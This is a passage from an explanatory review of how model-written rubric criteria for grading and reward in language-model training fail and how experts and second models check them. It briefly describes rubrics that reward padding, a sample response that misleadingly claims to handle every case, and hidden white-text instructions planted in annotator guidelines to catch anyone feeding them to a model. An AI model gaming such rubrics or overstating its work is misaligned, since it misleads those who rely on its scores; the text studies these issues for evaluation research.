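# Checking model-written rubric criteria before they are used for grading or reward

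## What a model-written criterion is and how it can be wrong

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics for essays and practical exams, which cannot be marked from an answer key, and AI researchers use them for much the same reason. A program cannot check a legal memo or a reply to a worried patient as easily as it can check a sum, so the grader needs smaller questions with clearer answers, such as whether the reply names the warning signs and whether it avoids inventing a dose. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call a rubric "atomic" when each criterion is a yes-or-no proposition, which is the form that suits automatic grading best.

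A criterion is one line of a rubric. It usually has a weight, which is the number of points a response earns by meeting it. One language model, the author model, writes the criteria. A second, the judge (some papers call it the verifier), reads a response and decides whether it meets each criterion.

Human specialists can write criteria too, but it takes a lot of work. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark, Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. Training a model can require many more prompts, so researchers use author models to write the criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 prompts in medicine and science. They gave the models a reference answer to each prompt as a substitute for an expert's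 guidance.

### From criteria to a score

The usual score is the weight of the criteria that a response passes, divided by the weight of all the criteria:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge passes the response on that criterion and 0 if not. The division puts rubrics of different lengths on one scale from 0 to 1. Gunjal and colleagues had the author model label each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and they set the weights by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

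Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain, and an author model writes these four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | pass | pass |
| Names a safer painkiller to ask a pharmacist about | 0.7 | fail | pass |
| Stays under 150 words | 0.3 | pass | fail |
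| Avoids telling the patient to stop taking warfarin | 0.9 | pass | pass |

Out of a maximum of 2.9 points, the first reply earns 2.2 and scores 0.76, and the second earns 2.6 and scores 0.90. The last criterion is a pitfall worded positively, so a reply gains points by avoiding the mistake. In the physician-written benchmarks that *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) examined, mistakes can carry negative points instead.

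Benchmarks average these scores over all prompts to grade a model, while training uses each score as a reward. Gunjal and colleagues had the model in training write sixteen responses to each prompt, and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judged them. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), then compares the sixteen scores and makes the better-scoring responses more likely. Because only differences within the group count, a silly criterion does no harm if all sixteen responses pass it, but if half of them fail, training pushes the model towards meeting it.

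Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and had it return a single rating from 1 to 10. Models trained this way did best overall. But because the judge returns one number instead of a verdict on each criterion, nobody can trace a strange reward to the criterion that caused it.

### Why the total does not locate the fault

The first reply's score of 0.76 has several possible explanations, and the total alone doesn't distinguish them. The reply may have named no safer painkiller, in which case the score is right. It may have named one that the judge overlooked. Or it may have told the patient to take nothing before speaking to the clinic, which may be the sounder advice, and lost points under the criterion for doing so. The task itself can also be at fault, if the question leaves out facts that any good reply would need. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) makes the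 same complaint about judging rubrics by their results, because a disappointing training run or poor agreement with human preferences can depend on the judge's behaviour and the task's wording as well as the rubric's quality.

Judges also make mistakes. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis by Mahmoud and colleagues of judges that credited responses they should have failed. In 36.0% of these errors, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. In another 34.6%, the response never made the required statement and the judge inferred it from context. These proportions were the same for strong and weak judges. The criterion is partly responsible for the first kind of error, which can't happen when a criterion has only one part.

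Replacing the model judge with a person helps show whether grading errors come from the rubric or the judge. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of response pairs with expert-written rubrics, asked two annotators to pick the better response in 100 pairs. They matched the reference preference 92% of the time with expert-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Google's Gemini, where chance is 50%. A hundred pairs is a small sample, but the gap is large, and a model's careless judging can't explain it because people did the judging.

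Dixit and Hosseini changed only the criteria and had the same judge regrade the same responses. They took criteria of the form "at least one of the following" from HealthBench Professional, a benchmark whose rubrics physicians wrote, and split each into separate criteria with equal shares of the points. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8.2 to 15.9 percentage points, depending on the answering model and the judge, because a response that met only one item no longer received full marks. Splitting criteria of the form "all of the following" raised scores on the affected conversations by 18.9 points, because partial credit became possible. A change in the judge's strictness would have moved both groups of scores in the same direction. The ranking of the six models did not change. Dixit and Hosseini point out that a shift in score does not prove the original criterion wrong, since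 the physician may have meant that one item was enough.

Errors in criteria matter more in training because they are repeated so many times. With 20,000 prompts and sixteen responses to each, one pass through the data produces 320,000 responses. Grading them with rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria takes between 2.2 and 6.4 million verdicts. A habit of the author model, such as always requiring a bulleted list, would affect the grading throughout. Reading the criteria beforehand takes little work by comparison.

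### Eight ways to fail

The most systematic list so far of ways rubrics fail is the RIFT taxonomy (the letters come from "rubric failure mode taxonomy"), which Qi and colleagues, mostly at the data company Snorkel AI, published in April 2026. Dixit and Hosseini sort its eight failure modes into four that occur in a single criterion and four that appear only in the rubric as a whole. Most of the examples below are shortened from the RIFT paper.

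| Failure mode | Where it sits | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Criterion | A word of praise with nothing to pin it down | "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Non-atomic | Criterion | Several requirements share one verdict | One 10-point item for a summary that is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
| Ungrounded | Criterion | A checkable fact with no answer key, source or procedure | "Totals are correct", for thirty invoices, with no totals supplied |
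| Misaligned or rigid | Criterion | The wrong goal, a false assumption or needless strictness | At least five academic citations, for a haiku about winter |
| Missing criteria | Rubric | A requirement of the prompt has no criterion | Points for tone and grammar only, when the prompt also sets a length and a subject line |
| Hackable | Rubric | Padding earns top marks | At least ten pros and ten cons, with no test of relevance |
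| Low signal | Rubric | Good and poor responses score about the same | For a cover letter: it is in English, is polite and mentions the job |
| Redundant | Rubric | One requirement counts more than once | Separate points for "clear writing" and "clarity of prose" |

The labels need to be kept distinct because different faults need different repairs. If a rubric has no criterion for something the prompt requires, the fault is labeled "missing criteria". If the criterion exists but depends on a word such as "professional", it is subjective. If the wording is plain but the judge has nothing to check against, as with the invoices, it is ungrounded. Strictness is a fault only when the author model invented it. If the prompt specifies exact field names in a data file, a criterion that requires exactly those names is justified. One criterion can also depend on another without being redundant. For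 example, code has to compile before it can pass its tests, but the two checks measure different things.

Missing or vague criteria let bad answers pass. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on improving model-written rubrics, gives an example of each. In the first, the rubric lacks an essential criterion, so a factual error in the response goes unchecked. In the second, the rubric includes the criterion but specifies it so loosely that an incorrect response passes.

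None of the eight modes directly concerns the weights. In a later revision of the taxonomy, Qi and colleagues split "misaligned" and "rigid" into separate modes, drop "low signal" and add "miscalibrated weighting", for nine in all. Their example is a rubric for a memo on whether to freeze a project for outside review. It gives five points each for the right filename, an error figure and clear headings, and one point for the right recommendation. A memo with the wrong recommendation can still score 15 out of 16, or 94%, even though each criterion might pass a careful reading of its text.

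### Where the list came from, and how far people agree on it

Qi and colleagues built the taxonomy from faults that three experts found in 85 rubrics. The experts worked in four rounds and made 255 annotations. The rubrics came from five collections, two written by people and three by models, and covered everyday instructions, coding, creative writing and long research reports. In the first round, the experts wrote down what was wrong with each rubric. GPT-5.2 condensed these notes into a draft list, which the experts revised. In later rounds, they applied the current labels, noted faults that no label covered, and revised the list again, until new rubrics revealed no new kinds of fault.

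There are eight modes partly because the instructions to GPT-5.2 set a target of seven to ten and told it to merge categories when in doubt. "Misaligned or rigid" looks like the result of such a merge, since a criterion that grades the wrong thing has little in common with one that grades the right thing too strictly.

In the final round the annotators agreed on 87% of their paired verdicts. Raw agreement flatters, though, because two people who hand out a common label at random will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

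$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For both "subjective" and "ungrounded" the annotators agreed 86.7% of the time, yet the kappas are 0.59 and 0.73. Working back through the formula, chance alone would have produced agreement of about 68% on the first label and 51% on the second.

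Qi and colleagues report a mean kappa of 0.64, but the eight values in their table average 0.68. This difference matters little. The kappas are probably based on few rubrics. When three annotators split over a label, two of their three pairs disagree, so one, two and three split verdicts in ten rubrics would give agreement rates of 93.3%, 86.7% and 80.0%, which are the rates in the paper. If there were only ten rubrics, changing a single verdict would noticeably change a kappa.

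The table shows these kappas next to the share of rubrics with each fault. The counts are the smallest whole numbers that give the percentages, and they are consistent with groups of only 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics.

| Failure mode | Kappa | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 0.59 | 52.6% (10 of 19) | 86.7% (26 of 30) |
| Non-atomic | 0.54 | 26.3% (5) | 60.0% (18) |
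| Ungrounded | 0.73 | 42.1% (8) | 46.7% (14) |
| Misaligned or rigid | 0.57 | 63.2% (12) | 20.0% (6) |
| Missing criteria | 0.69 | 47.4% (9) | 36.7% (11) |
| Hackable | 0.74 | 0.0% (0) | 13.3% (4) |
| Low signal | 0.86 | 21.1% (4) | 40.0% (12) |
| Redundant | 0.70 | 26.3% (5) | 23.3% (7) |

These figures suggest that models tend to write vague criteria, while humans tend to write criteria that are too narrow or measure the wrong thing. Both gaps are probably real, but their size is very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 to 60 percentage points for subjective rubrics and from 17 to 69 for misaligned or rigid ones. The gap in missing criteria means very little, because two fewer human-written rubrics with that label would erase it. The two groups also came from different collections with different prompts, so the tasks may explain some of the contrast.

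The finding on rigidity needs particular caution because Zhang and colleagues found something close to the reverse. They had a model rate 574 human-written and 732 model-written criteria for strictness and necessity. Criteria that were strict without being necessary made up 13.7% of the model-written set and 8.4% of the human-written one. But RIFT's annotators labelled whole rubrics, where one bad criterion is enough to earn the label, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted single criteria. Their human writers were also told to keep only essential requirements, and a senior reviewer removed the rest. Together, the studies give no good reason to trust either humans or models to avoid needlessly strict criteria.

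Qi and colleagues found that the judge disagreed with human preferences slightly more often when its rubric had more failure modes. Rubrics averaged 3.66 failure modes where the judge and humans disagreed and 3.15 where they agreed. The correlation of 0.162 is statistically significant but accounts for under 3% of the variation. Counting failure modes is a crude measure because it gives a duplicated line about clarity the same weight as the absence of the one criterion that matters, which can reverse a verdict by itself.

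### All the cases of SQL

A request in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark shows such a reversal. The user wants generic Java code to convert SQL queries into MongoDB queries and "to handle all the cases". SQL is the standard language for querying databases made of tables, while MongoDB stores documents and has its own query language. The experts who wrote the reference rubric judged a converter for every case to be unrealistic.

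Their rubric's three criteria therefore require the response to acknowledge that "all cases" is out of reach, state which part of SQL it supports and which it excludes, and supply code for the supported part. The model-written rubric requires the Visitor programming pattern and specific libraries that the user never mentioned, such as JSqlParser. It treats "all cases" as a condition that the code has to fulfil, and it has no criterion about feasibility.

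Response A offers a partial converter that matches text patterns, and claims that it handles everything. Response B states that full conversion is infeasible and offers a converter for a defined subset. Under the experts' rubric, A fails for its misleading claim and B passes. Under the model-written rubric, A passes the implementation checklist and B fails for being incomplete.

This rubric has three of the faults listed in RIFT. Its library and pattern requirements are rigid, it falsely assumes that all cases are achievable, and it has no feasibility criterion. Response B would still fail on completeness if the library requirement, the most conspicuous flaw, were deleted. If a feasibility criterion were added and nothing else changed, the rubric would reward a response for admitting a limit and then penalise it for having one. The judge applied the rubric as written, so a better judge would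 only have reached the same wrong verdict more reliably.

The paper uses the same request again to illustrate the opposite fault, in which the judge has the experts' rubric and still chooses wrongly. Zhang and colleagues describe the two responses differently in this example. One attempts the conversion in code that does not compile, and the other compiles but leaves the conversion logic as comments. The judge focused on whether the code compiled and chose the second response, although it failed the criteria about performing the conversion. Rewriting the model-written rubric would not have prevented this error.

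The experts' rubric is also open to objection. A user who writes "all the cases" may mean only the common ones, but a competent converter that lists the queries it supports would lose a point if it didn't also state that full coverage is impossible. An annotator could fairly call that criterion rigid.

A second case from the benchmark is harder to dispute. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The experts' rubric rewards a response that asks for the missing rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so a response that assumes 3% and computes a figure passes, while one that asks for the rate fails because it gives no number. Checking the arithmetic is a sensible requirement for a savings problem, so the fault is noticed only when someone rereads the prompt and sees that the rate is missing.

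## Expert review of a sample of criteria

The simplest way to check model-written criteria is to have a person who knows the subject read them next to the prompt. This check exposes the fault in the savings example. Specialists can't read hundreds of thousands of criteria, so researchers usually give them a random sample and use it to estimate how often the author model makes mistakes.

### What the reviewers do

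Reviewers need to see whole rubrics. Someone who reads a single criterion can judge whether it is true, but not whether another criterion repeats it or whether the rubric leaves something out. So each reviewer gets the prompt, any documents that came with it, and the full list of criteria with their weights, and answers four questions about each criterion:

- Correct: would meeting it make a response better, or at least no worse?
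- Necessary: could a good response do without it?
- Clear: would two graders look for the same thing?
- Checkable: does the judge have the facts it needs to decide?

A criterion can do well on one review question and badly on another. In the warfarin rubric, "Stays under 150 words" is clear and easy to check, but the patient set no word limit, so a reviewer would probably call it unnecessary. "Names a safer painkiller to ask a pharmacist about" is also clear, but a pharmacist might call it incorrect.

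Reviewers also have to identify missing criteria, which is harder because nothing on the page prompts them. One solution is to have them write their own rubric first. Three annotators did this for *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark based on business cases. They wrote an average of 10.7 criteria per question, and two annotators' rubrics for the same question differed by an average of 3.6 criteria. They then rated the model-written rubric "acceptable" or "mainly acceptable" in all ten assignments that the three shared. These ratings suggest that the model-written rubrics had no gross omissions, although a "mainly acceptable" rubric can still contain a bad criterion. The method also takes more work, because each reviewer has to write a full rubric before checking the model's.

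At least two people should review each rubric, so that the researchers can measure how far they agree. RIFT's annotators, who had a shared list of faults and several rounds of practice, reached kappas between 0.54 and 0.86. Agreement can be much lower without a shared standard. In a study at Google, *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), three of the researchers each wrote a rubric for five software bugs and used it to judge 52 patches (proposed code changes). Their verdicts agreed with a kappa of only 0.31.

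The rubrics caused much of this disagreement. When the same person judged the patches again with a colleague's rubric, the two sets of verdicts had a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49. When two people used the same rubric, their verdicts had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.84. The study is small, but it suggests that one expert's approval of a criterion is weak evidence, because an equally qualified colleague may have different requirements.

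### The 84% approval rate

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) reports a review of this kind for criteria used to judge research plans. Llama-4-Maverick read published papers and turned each into a research goal with a list of criteria that a good plan should meet. The researchers recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to review 100 goals with ten criteria each. Three experts reviewed each goal and had 45 minutes for it, or 225 hours in all. Rating the criteria took only part of that time, since the experts also compared two plans for each goal, scored them and checked both against every criterion.

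The experts rated each criterion from 1 to 5:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Contradicts the goal, so that meeting it makes the plan worse |
| 2 | Unimportant, and a good plan can skip it |
| 3 | A design choice or useful extra, where a good plan may do something else |
| 4 | An important component, probably necessary for a good plan |
| 5 | A must-have, without which the plan is not good |

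The average score was 4.3, and 84% of the criteria scored 4 or more. The paper's abstract describes this as experts approving 84% of the "rubrics", but the figure is a percentage of individual criteria.

Goel and colleagues don't break down the other 16% by score or by type of fault. Given the overall average, the rejected criteria could all have scored 3, with the approved ones averaging about 4.55, or all have scored 1, with the approved ones averaging about 4.93. These two cases would affect training very differently, because a criterion that deserves a 3 penalises good plans that take another route, while one that deserves a 1 rewards making the plan worse.

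One of the published rubrics shows how a criterion might earn a 3. Its goal is to design an automated system that improves the documentation language models read when they use software tools. One criterion requires the system to be fully automated, which the goal already specifies. Another requires it to stop revising once successive versions of the documentation are similar enough. This looks like the source paper's solution. A different plan might stop when the model's tool calls no longer fail, so a reviewer could reasonably call the criterion a design choice.

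The 84% mainly measures necessity, because experts were asked to score how important each criterion was for achieving the goal. They did not separately rate clarity or checkability, and nobody asked them what was missing. A vague criterion about something essential could therefore score 5.

The result also applies to a narrower set of criteria than the ones used in training. The 100 goals came from the test set, which Goel and colleagues built from papers that conferences had highlighted or selected for talks, roughly the top 2%. The 6,872 machine-learning goals in the training set came from accepted papers in general. The same model wrote the criteria for both sets, and a second model cut each list from fifteen criteria to ten before the expert review, so the training criteria may be just as good. But the experts didn't read them or the criteria for medicine and other sciences.

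During a pilot, Goel and colleagues caught an annotator using a language model to do the work. They then added instructions to the guidelines in white text, which a person would not see but a model would read if an annotator pasted the document in. One of these instructions was to "sometimes say 1" when rating a criterion. Anyone who buys expert review from an annotation service needs a similar precaution, because annotators may use a model to do the review.

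### Reviewing the judge is a different check

The same experts judged whether each plan met each criterion, so their verdicts can be compared with those of three model judges. When most of the experts said that a plan failed a criterion, the models agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but when most said that it passed, the models agreed only 22% to 49% of the time. Some of this gap comes from the experts, whom Goel and colleagues describe as generally lenient. Still, experts can approve most of the criteria and then disagree with much of the models' grading.

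Conversely, experts can accept the grading when nobody has examined the criteria. In *R²-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write rubrics for creative writing and research reports. They describe their validation as a test of rubric quality. They took 100 training cases, 50 of each type, and had a Qwen model write the responses. Three model judges scored these responses, and three experts reviewed each judge's scores and reasons. The experts agreed with both the scores and the reasons in 90.3% of cases.

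This result is evidence about the judges. A judge that followed the flawed savings rubric and failed the better response would have applied the rubric correctly, and an expert could fairly agree with the evaluation. Another expert might reject the score as absurd, so bad criteria may account for some of the remaining 9.7%, but we can't tell how much is due to them and how much to careless judging. Liu and colleagues also report that the judges' average scores on the prompt-specific criteria were close, at 0.81 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averages can be close even when judges disagree about individual responses, and all three judges can give the same score when the criterion is bad.

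*MERIT* (2026), a project that trains a model to match papers with suitable peer reviewers, checked its criteria and its judge separately, so a poor result would indicate which one needed repair. For the criteria, annotators examined all 405 from a random sample of 100 papers. They applied one test to the 189 core criteria and another to the 216 secondary ones, and approved most of both. For the judge, five annotators and the judge model evaluated the same assessments of 100 pairs of papers and reviewers. The judge's F1 score against the annotators' majority was over 82%. F1 accounts for both wrongly passed and wrongly failed items.

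### What a sample can establish

Suppose reviewers read 100 randomly chosen criteria and find nothing wrong. If the true share of flawed criteria is $p$, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest defect rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

So a clean sample of 100 is compatible with a defect rate as high as about 3%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this limit. Gunjal and colleagues' 40,000 rubrics contain between 280,000 and 800,000 criteria, so a 3% defect rate would mean 8,400 to 24,000 defective criteria. For the ten assignments in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, the exact calculation gives 26%, so about a quarter of the model-written rubrics could be unacceptable without the annotators having seen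 one.

A sample shows what the author model does often, but it can easily miss rare faults. If the model requires a bulleted list in a tenth of its criteria, a sample of 100 criteria will almost certainly include several examples. A dangerous fault that affects one criterion in a thousand has only a 10% chance of appearing. A sample can also miss faults that are concentrated in a small part of the data. If 5% of the prompts concern children's medicine and a fifth of the criteria for those prompts are wrong, a random sample of 100 criteria has a 37% chance of missing all of these faults. Researchers can avoid this by drawing a separate sample from each subject and reviewing more criteria where a mistake would do the most harm.

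The share of sound criteria also gives a flattering impression of the rubrics. If 16% of criteria are flawed, and the flaws occur independently, the chance that a ten-criterion rubric has none is

$$0.84^{10} \approx 0.17$$

The average rubric would have 1.6 flawed criteria, and if flaws were independent, only about 17% of rubrics would have none. Flaws probably aren't independent, because a model that misreads a prompt may write several bad criteria for it. At one extreme, all the flaws would fall in 16% of the rubrics and the other 84% would be clean. If the flaws were spread evenly, every rubric could have at least one. Anyone who reviews whole rubrics can count the clean ones, and should report that number alongside the approval rate for single criteria.

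Clustering also makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. With $m$ criteria per rubric and a correlation $\rho$ between the faults in one rubric, the number of criteria has to be divided by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Goel and colleagues' 1,000 criteria came from 100 rubrics. If the correlation were 0.2, which is only a guess, the divisor would be 2.8 and the 1,000 criteria would give about as much information as 360 independent ones. The margin of error around 84% would grow from 2.3 to 3.8 percentage points. Reading more rubrics would narrow it more than spending longer on each.

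These figures describe how one author model, with one set of instructions, writes criteria for one kind of task. They don't show that any particular unread criterion is sound. Deleting the flawed criteria that the reviewers found would improve only the sample. It is more useful to look for a pattern in the faults, change the author model's instructions, generate the criteria again and draw a new sample. A new sample is also needed when the author model or the subject changes.

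### Reviewing every rubric

People can check every rubric in a benchmark with a hundred tasks. Shi and colleagues did this for 50 software bugs. Gemini 2.5 Pro used each bug's description and accepted fix to draft a rubric for judging other patches. One developer corrected each draft and recorded the reasons, and a second confirmed the changes.

The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, or 88%. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 16% of criteria that Goel and colleagues' experts rejected, because a single bad line is enough for a whole rubric to need editing. The median edit amounted to only 14% of the draft's length, and no draft needed a complete rewrite.

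| Reason for the edit | Rubrics affected, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Superfluous requirements | 31 |
| Requirements copied too closely from the accepted fix | 10 |
| Factual errors and invented explanations | 9 |
| Wrong scope, such as which files a fix may change | 6 |
| Inconsistent format or terms | 5 |

The developers deleted text from 39 rubrics and added text to only three. Shi and colleagues conclude that the author model tends to write too much. That is plausible, but readers are also better at objecting to what is on the page than at noticing what is missing, so the small number of additions is weak evidence that the drafts were complete.

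The edits improved the grading. The judge's acceptance rate for patches that people considered valid rose from 66% with the draft rubrics to 93% with the edited ones, and its kappa with the human verdicts rose from 0.38 to 0.57. Part of this gain comes from the way the comparison was set up, because the people had used the edited rubrics to reach their own verdicts. A judge with the same rubrics would probably agree with them more often even if the edits were arbitrary.

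Even with better criteria, the judge disagreed with the human verdict on 25 of the 115 patches. Shi and colleagues found that in ten of these cases the judge had overlooked a requirement in the rubric, a mistake that improving the criteria further might not prevent. They attributed six other disagreements to unclear or conflicting wording.

Full review takes far more time than reviewing a sample. *PPT-Eval* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports about 150 hours of human work on 120 model-drafted rubrics for PowerPoint tasks, or 75 minutes per rubric. Six experts revised the drafts, then exchanged them for a second round. The work took this long partly because the rubrics contain small programs that inspect the finished slides. When Gandhi and colleagues later tried the rubrics for 30 of the tasks on slides of known quality, they still found more problems to fix.

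Writing a simpler rubric from scratch can take less time than that. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 accepted rubrics for medical notes, or 17.7 minutes each. At $100 an hour, each cost about $29.50, while a model-written rubric cost about two cents. Nearly all the cost of a checked rubric is therefore human time, so a model's draft saves money only if correcting it takes less time than writing a rubric by hand.

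The last column of this table applies each study's rate to the 6,872 machine-learning rubrics in Goel and colleagues' training set.

| Study | Human work | Rubrics | Hours | Hours for 6,872 rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Three experts rate the criteria and compare two plans | 100 | 225 | 15,500 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Experts revise drafts in two rounds | 120 | 150 | 8,600 |
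| *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* | Clinicians write rubrics | 3,108 | 919 | 2,000 |

The tasks differ too much for the rates to transfer exactly, but even the lowest estimate is more than a year of full-time work for one person, and 6,872 rubrics is a small training set. Reviewing a sample of 100 rubrics takes the same time however large the full set is.

When people grade with the rubrics, they can check each one before using it. In *ReportLogic* (2026), which evaluates the logic of long research reports, annotators first confirmed that a generated rubric asked about the right quality and that its examples of good and bad work matched the question. They flagged faulty rubrics, and the model that had written them wrote replacements. This check adds little work to a human grading study, but it can't help in training, where no person uses the rubrics.

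### Reviewers change their minds when they see responses

People often discover what they want from an answer by reading some answers. Shankar and colleagues (2024) described this as "criteria drift". *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as evaluators adding, splitting and revising criteria as they see more outputs. A reviewer who reads only the prompt and the rubric may therefore approve a criterion, then object to it after seeing how it scores a good response.

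Shi and colleagues' study seems to contain an example. The developers deleted requirements they considered superfluous, including "changes must be minimal". Three people then used the edited rubrics to judge the 115 patches and disagreed about 34 of them. Nine of the disagreements were over whether to accept a patch that changed more than it needed to. Shi and colleagues now suggest a general rule that any patch with unnecessary changes is invalid. The purpose of the deleted requirement became clear only when people had real patches to judge.

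Eight more of the 34 disagreements came from unclear, incomplete or conflicting wording that remained after two developers had reviewed the rubrics. Shi and colleagues propose that reviewers try each rubric on a varied set of patches before approving it.

Some studies already have people work with examples of what the criteria will grade. Goel and colleagues had experts compare two plans before seeing the criteria. Gandhi and colleagues told reviewers to imitate different degrees of success so they could see whether a half-finished task earned partial credit. The clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* had trouble writing rubrics that separated the best notes from the worst, and one described this as finding "a distinction without meaningful difference". A reviewer would be unlikely to notice that problem without seeing the notes.

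Besides adding reading, showing responses can distort the review. A reviewer who already prefers one response may approve the criteria that favour it, and criteria revised to suit two responses may not suit a third. It helps to show several responses of different quality, from more than one model and without the models' names, and to collect one rating before the responses appear and another afterwards. The difference between the two ratings shows how much a review without responses would have missed.

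### When the author model knows more than the reviewer

Reviewers can only catch errors they can recognise, and the author model sometimes has more information than they do. Llama-4-Maverick had the full text of each paper when it wrote Goel and colleagues' criteria, while the experts received the research goal, the plans and the criteria. The instructions said it was fine if they had never seen the paper. An expert in that position might wrongly reject a criterion because the reason for it is only in the paper, or accept an invented requirement because it sounds sensible. As author models improve, they may also know more about the subject than the available reviewers, which would make both mistakes more likely.

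Giving reviewers the sources lets them check facts without being experts. If a criterion says that a drug needs a lower dose in kidney disease, a reviewer with a link to the relevant guideline can check the claim by reading carefully. Sources are less help in deciding whether a good response has to mention the dose at all, because there may be no source that answers that question directly.

Reference answers help with that question, but they introduce a bias. Shi and colleagues' three raters all had the bug report and the accepted fix when they wrote their own rubrics, and their verdicts still had a kappa of only 0.31. The model that drafted rubrics had the same material, and in ten of its 50 drafts it treated details of the accepted fix as requirements. The experienced engineers who reviewed those drafts noticed this, but a less expert reviewer might well assume that a criterion is right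 because it matches the reference answer.

A model can also criticise the criteria, leaving the reviewer to weigh its objections. Bai and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this approach. Their tool rates a user's rubric against a "rubric-of-rubrics", a list of the qualities a good rubric should have, then explains the ratings and suggests changes. In an experiment with 36 participants, people who used the tool created better rubrics than those who had a read-only version or ordinary written feedback from a model.

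However, a language model scored the results, although Bai and colleagues compared its scores with those of two human experts. The participants were also improving rubrics they had written themselves. The experiment shows that a model's comments can help people express what they want, but it doesn't test whether people can spot a false medical claim in a criterion written by a model that knows more medicine than they do. A fluent critique that defends the false claim could even make people less likely to spot it.

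Researchers can measure how much assistance helps reviewers by planting errors. They take criteria that specialists have already verified, alter some of them (by inserting a wrong dose, say, or a requirement that contradicts the prompt), and mix them into the sample. One group of reviewers works unaided, and others have sources, a reference answer or a model's critique. Researchers then compare the share of planted errors that each group catches. They also compare the share of sound criteria that each group rejects, because the assistance may only have made reviewers more likely to reject any criterion.

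## Having a second model read the criteria

People would need thousands of hours to review 6,872 rubrics, but a language model can read them all for a small fraction of the cost. In the cheapest check, a model other than the one that wrote the criteria compares each criterion with written guidelines and deletes or flags any that violate the guidelines.

The reviewing model in *RubricArmor* checks that each criterion tests one thing, includes the facts needed to apply it and does not overlap with another. The reviewer can approve or reject a revised set of criteria but cannot rewrite it. In *APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), several models propose criteria for each prompt. An "Auditor" model then marks each criterion to keep, modify or delete, and another model revises the wording and weights.

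### The co-scientist filter

Goel and colleagues describe such a filter in detail. Their author model, Llama-4-Maverick, drafted up to three samples from each research paper, each with a research goal, fifteen criteria and a reference solution. A different model, Claude-4-Sonnet, then checked the samples:

1. For each criterion, Claude listed which of five guidelines it broke. A criterion should test a must-have feature, catch a plausible failure, be easy to grade, concern the plan and not its results, and be challenging.
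2. Claude named five criteria to remove because they broke guidelines or overlapped with others.
3. Claude graded the reference solution against the ten remaining criteria, in the same way that it would later grade other plans.
4. The researchers averaged the scores for the goal, the criteria and the solution, and kept the best sample from each paper.

The criteria are scored by the share of guidelines they satisfy. In one of the three subject areas, the original fifteen averaged 0.903, or about one violation for every two criteria. The ten that Claude kept averaged 0.968, or about one violation for every six. These averages imply that the five deleted criteria averaged 0.773, or slightly more than one violation each.

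This improvement is almost automatic, because Claude listed the violations, used them to choose which criteria to delete, and the same violations determined the scores before and after. Deleting the lowest marks from a list raises its average even if the marks are arbitrary. Experts later judged 84% of the surviving criteria necessary, but they never saw the deleted ones, so we don't know whether they would have rated those lower. Mixing some deleted criteria into the experts' lists, unlabelled, would have answered this with little extra work.

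Grading the reference solution adds some new information, because a low score can mean that the criteria are too strict or ambiguous. But Goel and colleagues note that it may instead mean that the goal is too vague or the solution is badly summarised. The check is also poor at catching needless criteria, because Llama had the rubric when it wrote the solution and was told to address everything in it. If a criterion required something pointless, the solution would probably include it and pass.

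Filtering made little difference in training. A small model trained on the filtered samples met 29.7% of the criteria in a validation set, compared with 28.8% without filtering (both ±0.9 points). Goel and colleagues label this comparison "best of 3" filtering, so it may test only the choice among samples in step 4, not the deletion of criteria.

The filter also removes five criteria from every list, so a list with two bad criteria loses at least three sound ones, and a list with eight bad criteria keeps at least three of them. Claude can't add a missing criterion, and it read the criteria without the source paper, so it couldn't check their facts against it.

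### Comparing the reader with experts

Judging a filter by its own scores is circular, so checking it requires independent labels. The RIFT project has done this in two ways. Qi and colleagues first compared the labels from automated detectors with expert labels on 50 rubrics. Later, in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) planted known faults in rubrics and tested whether a model could name them.

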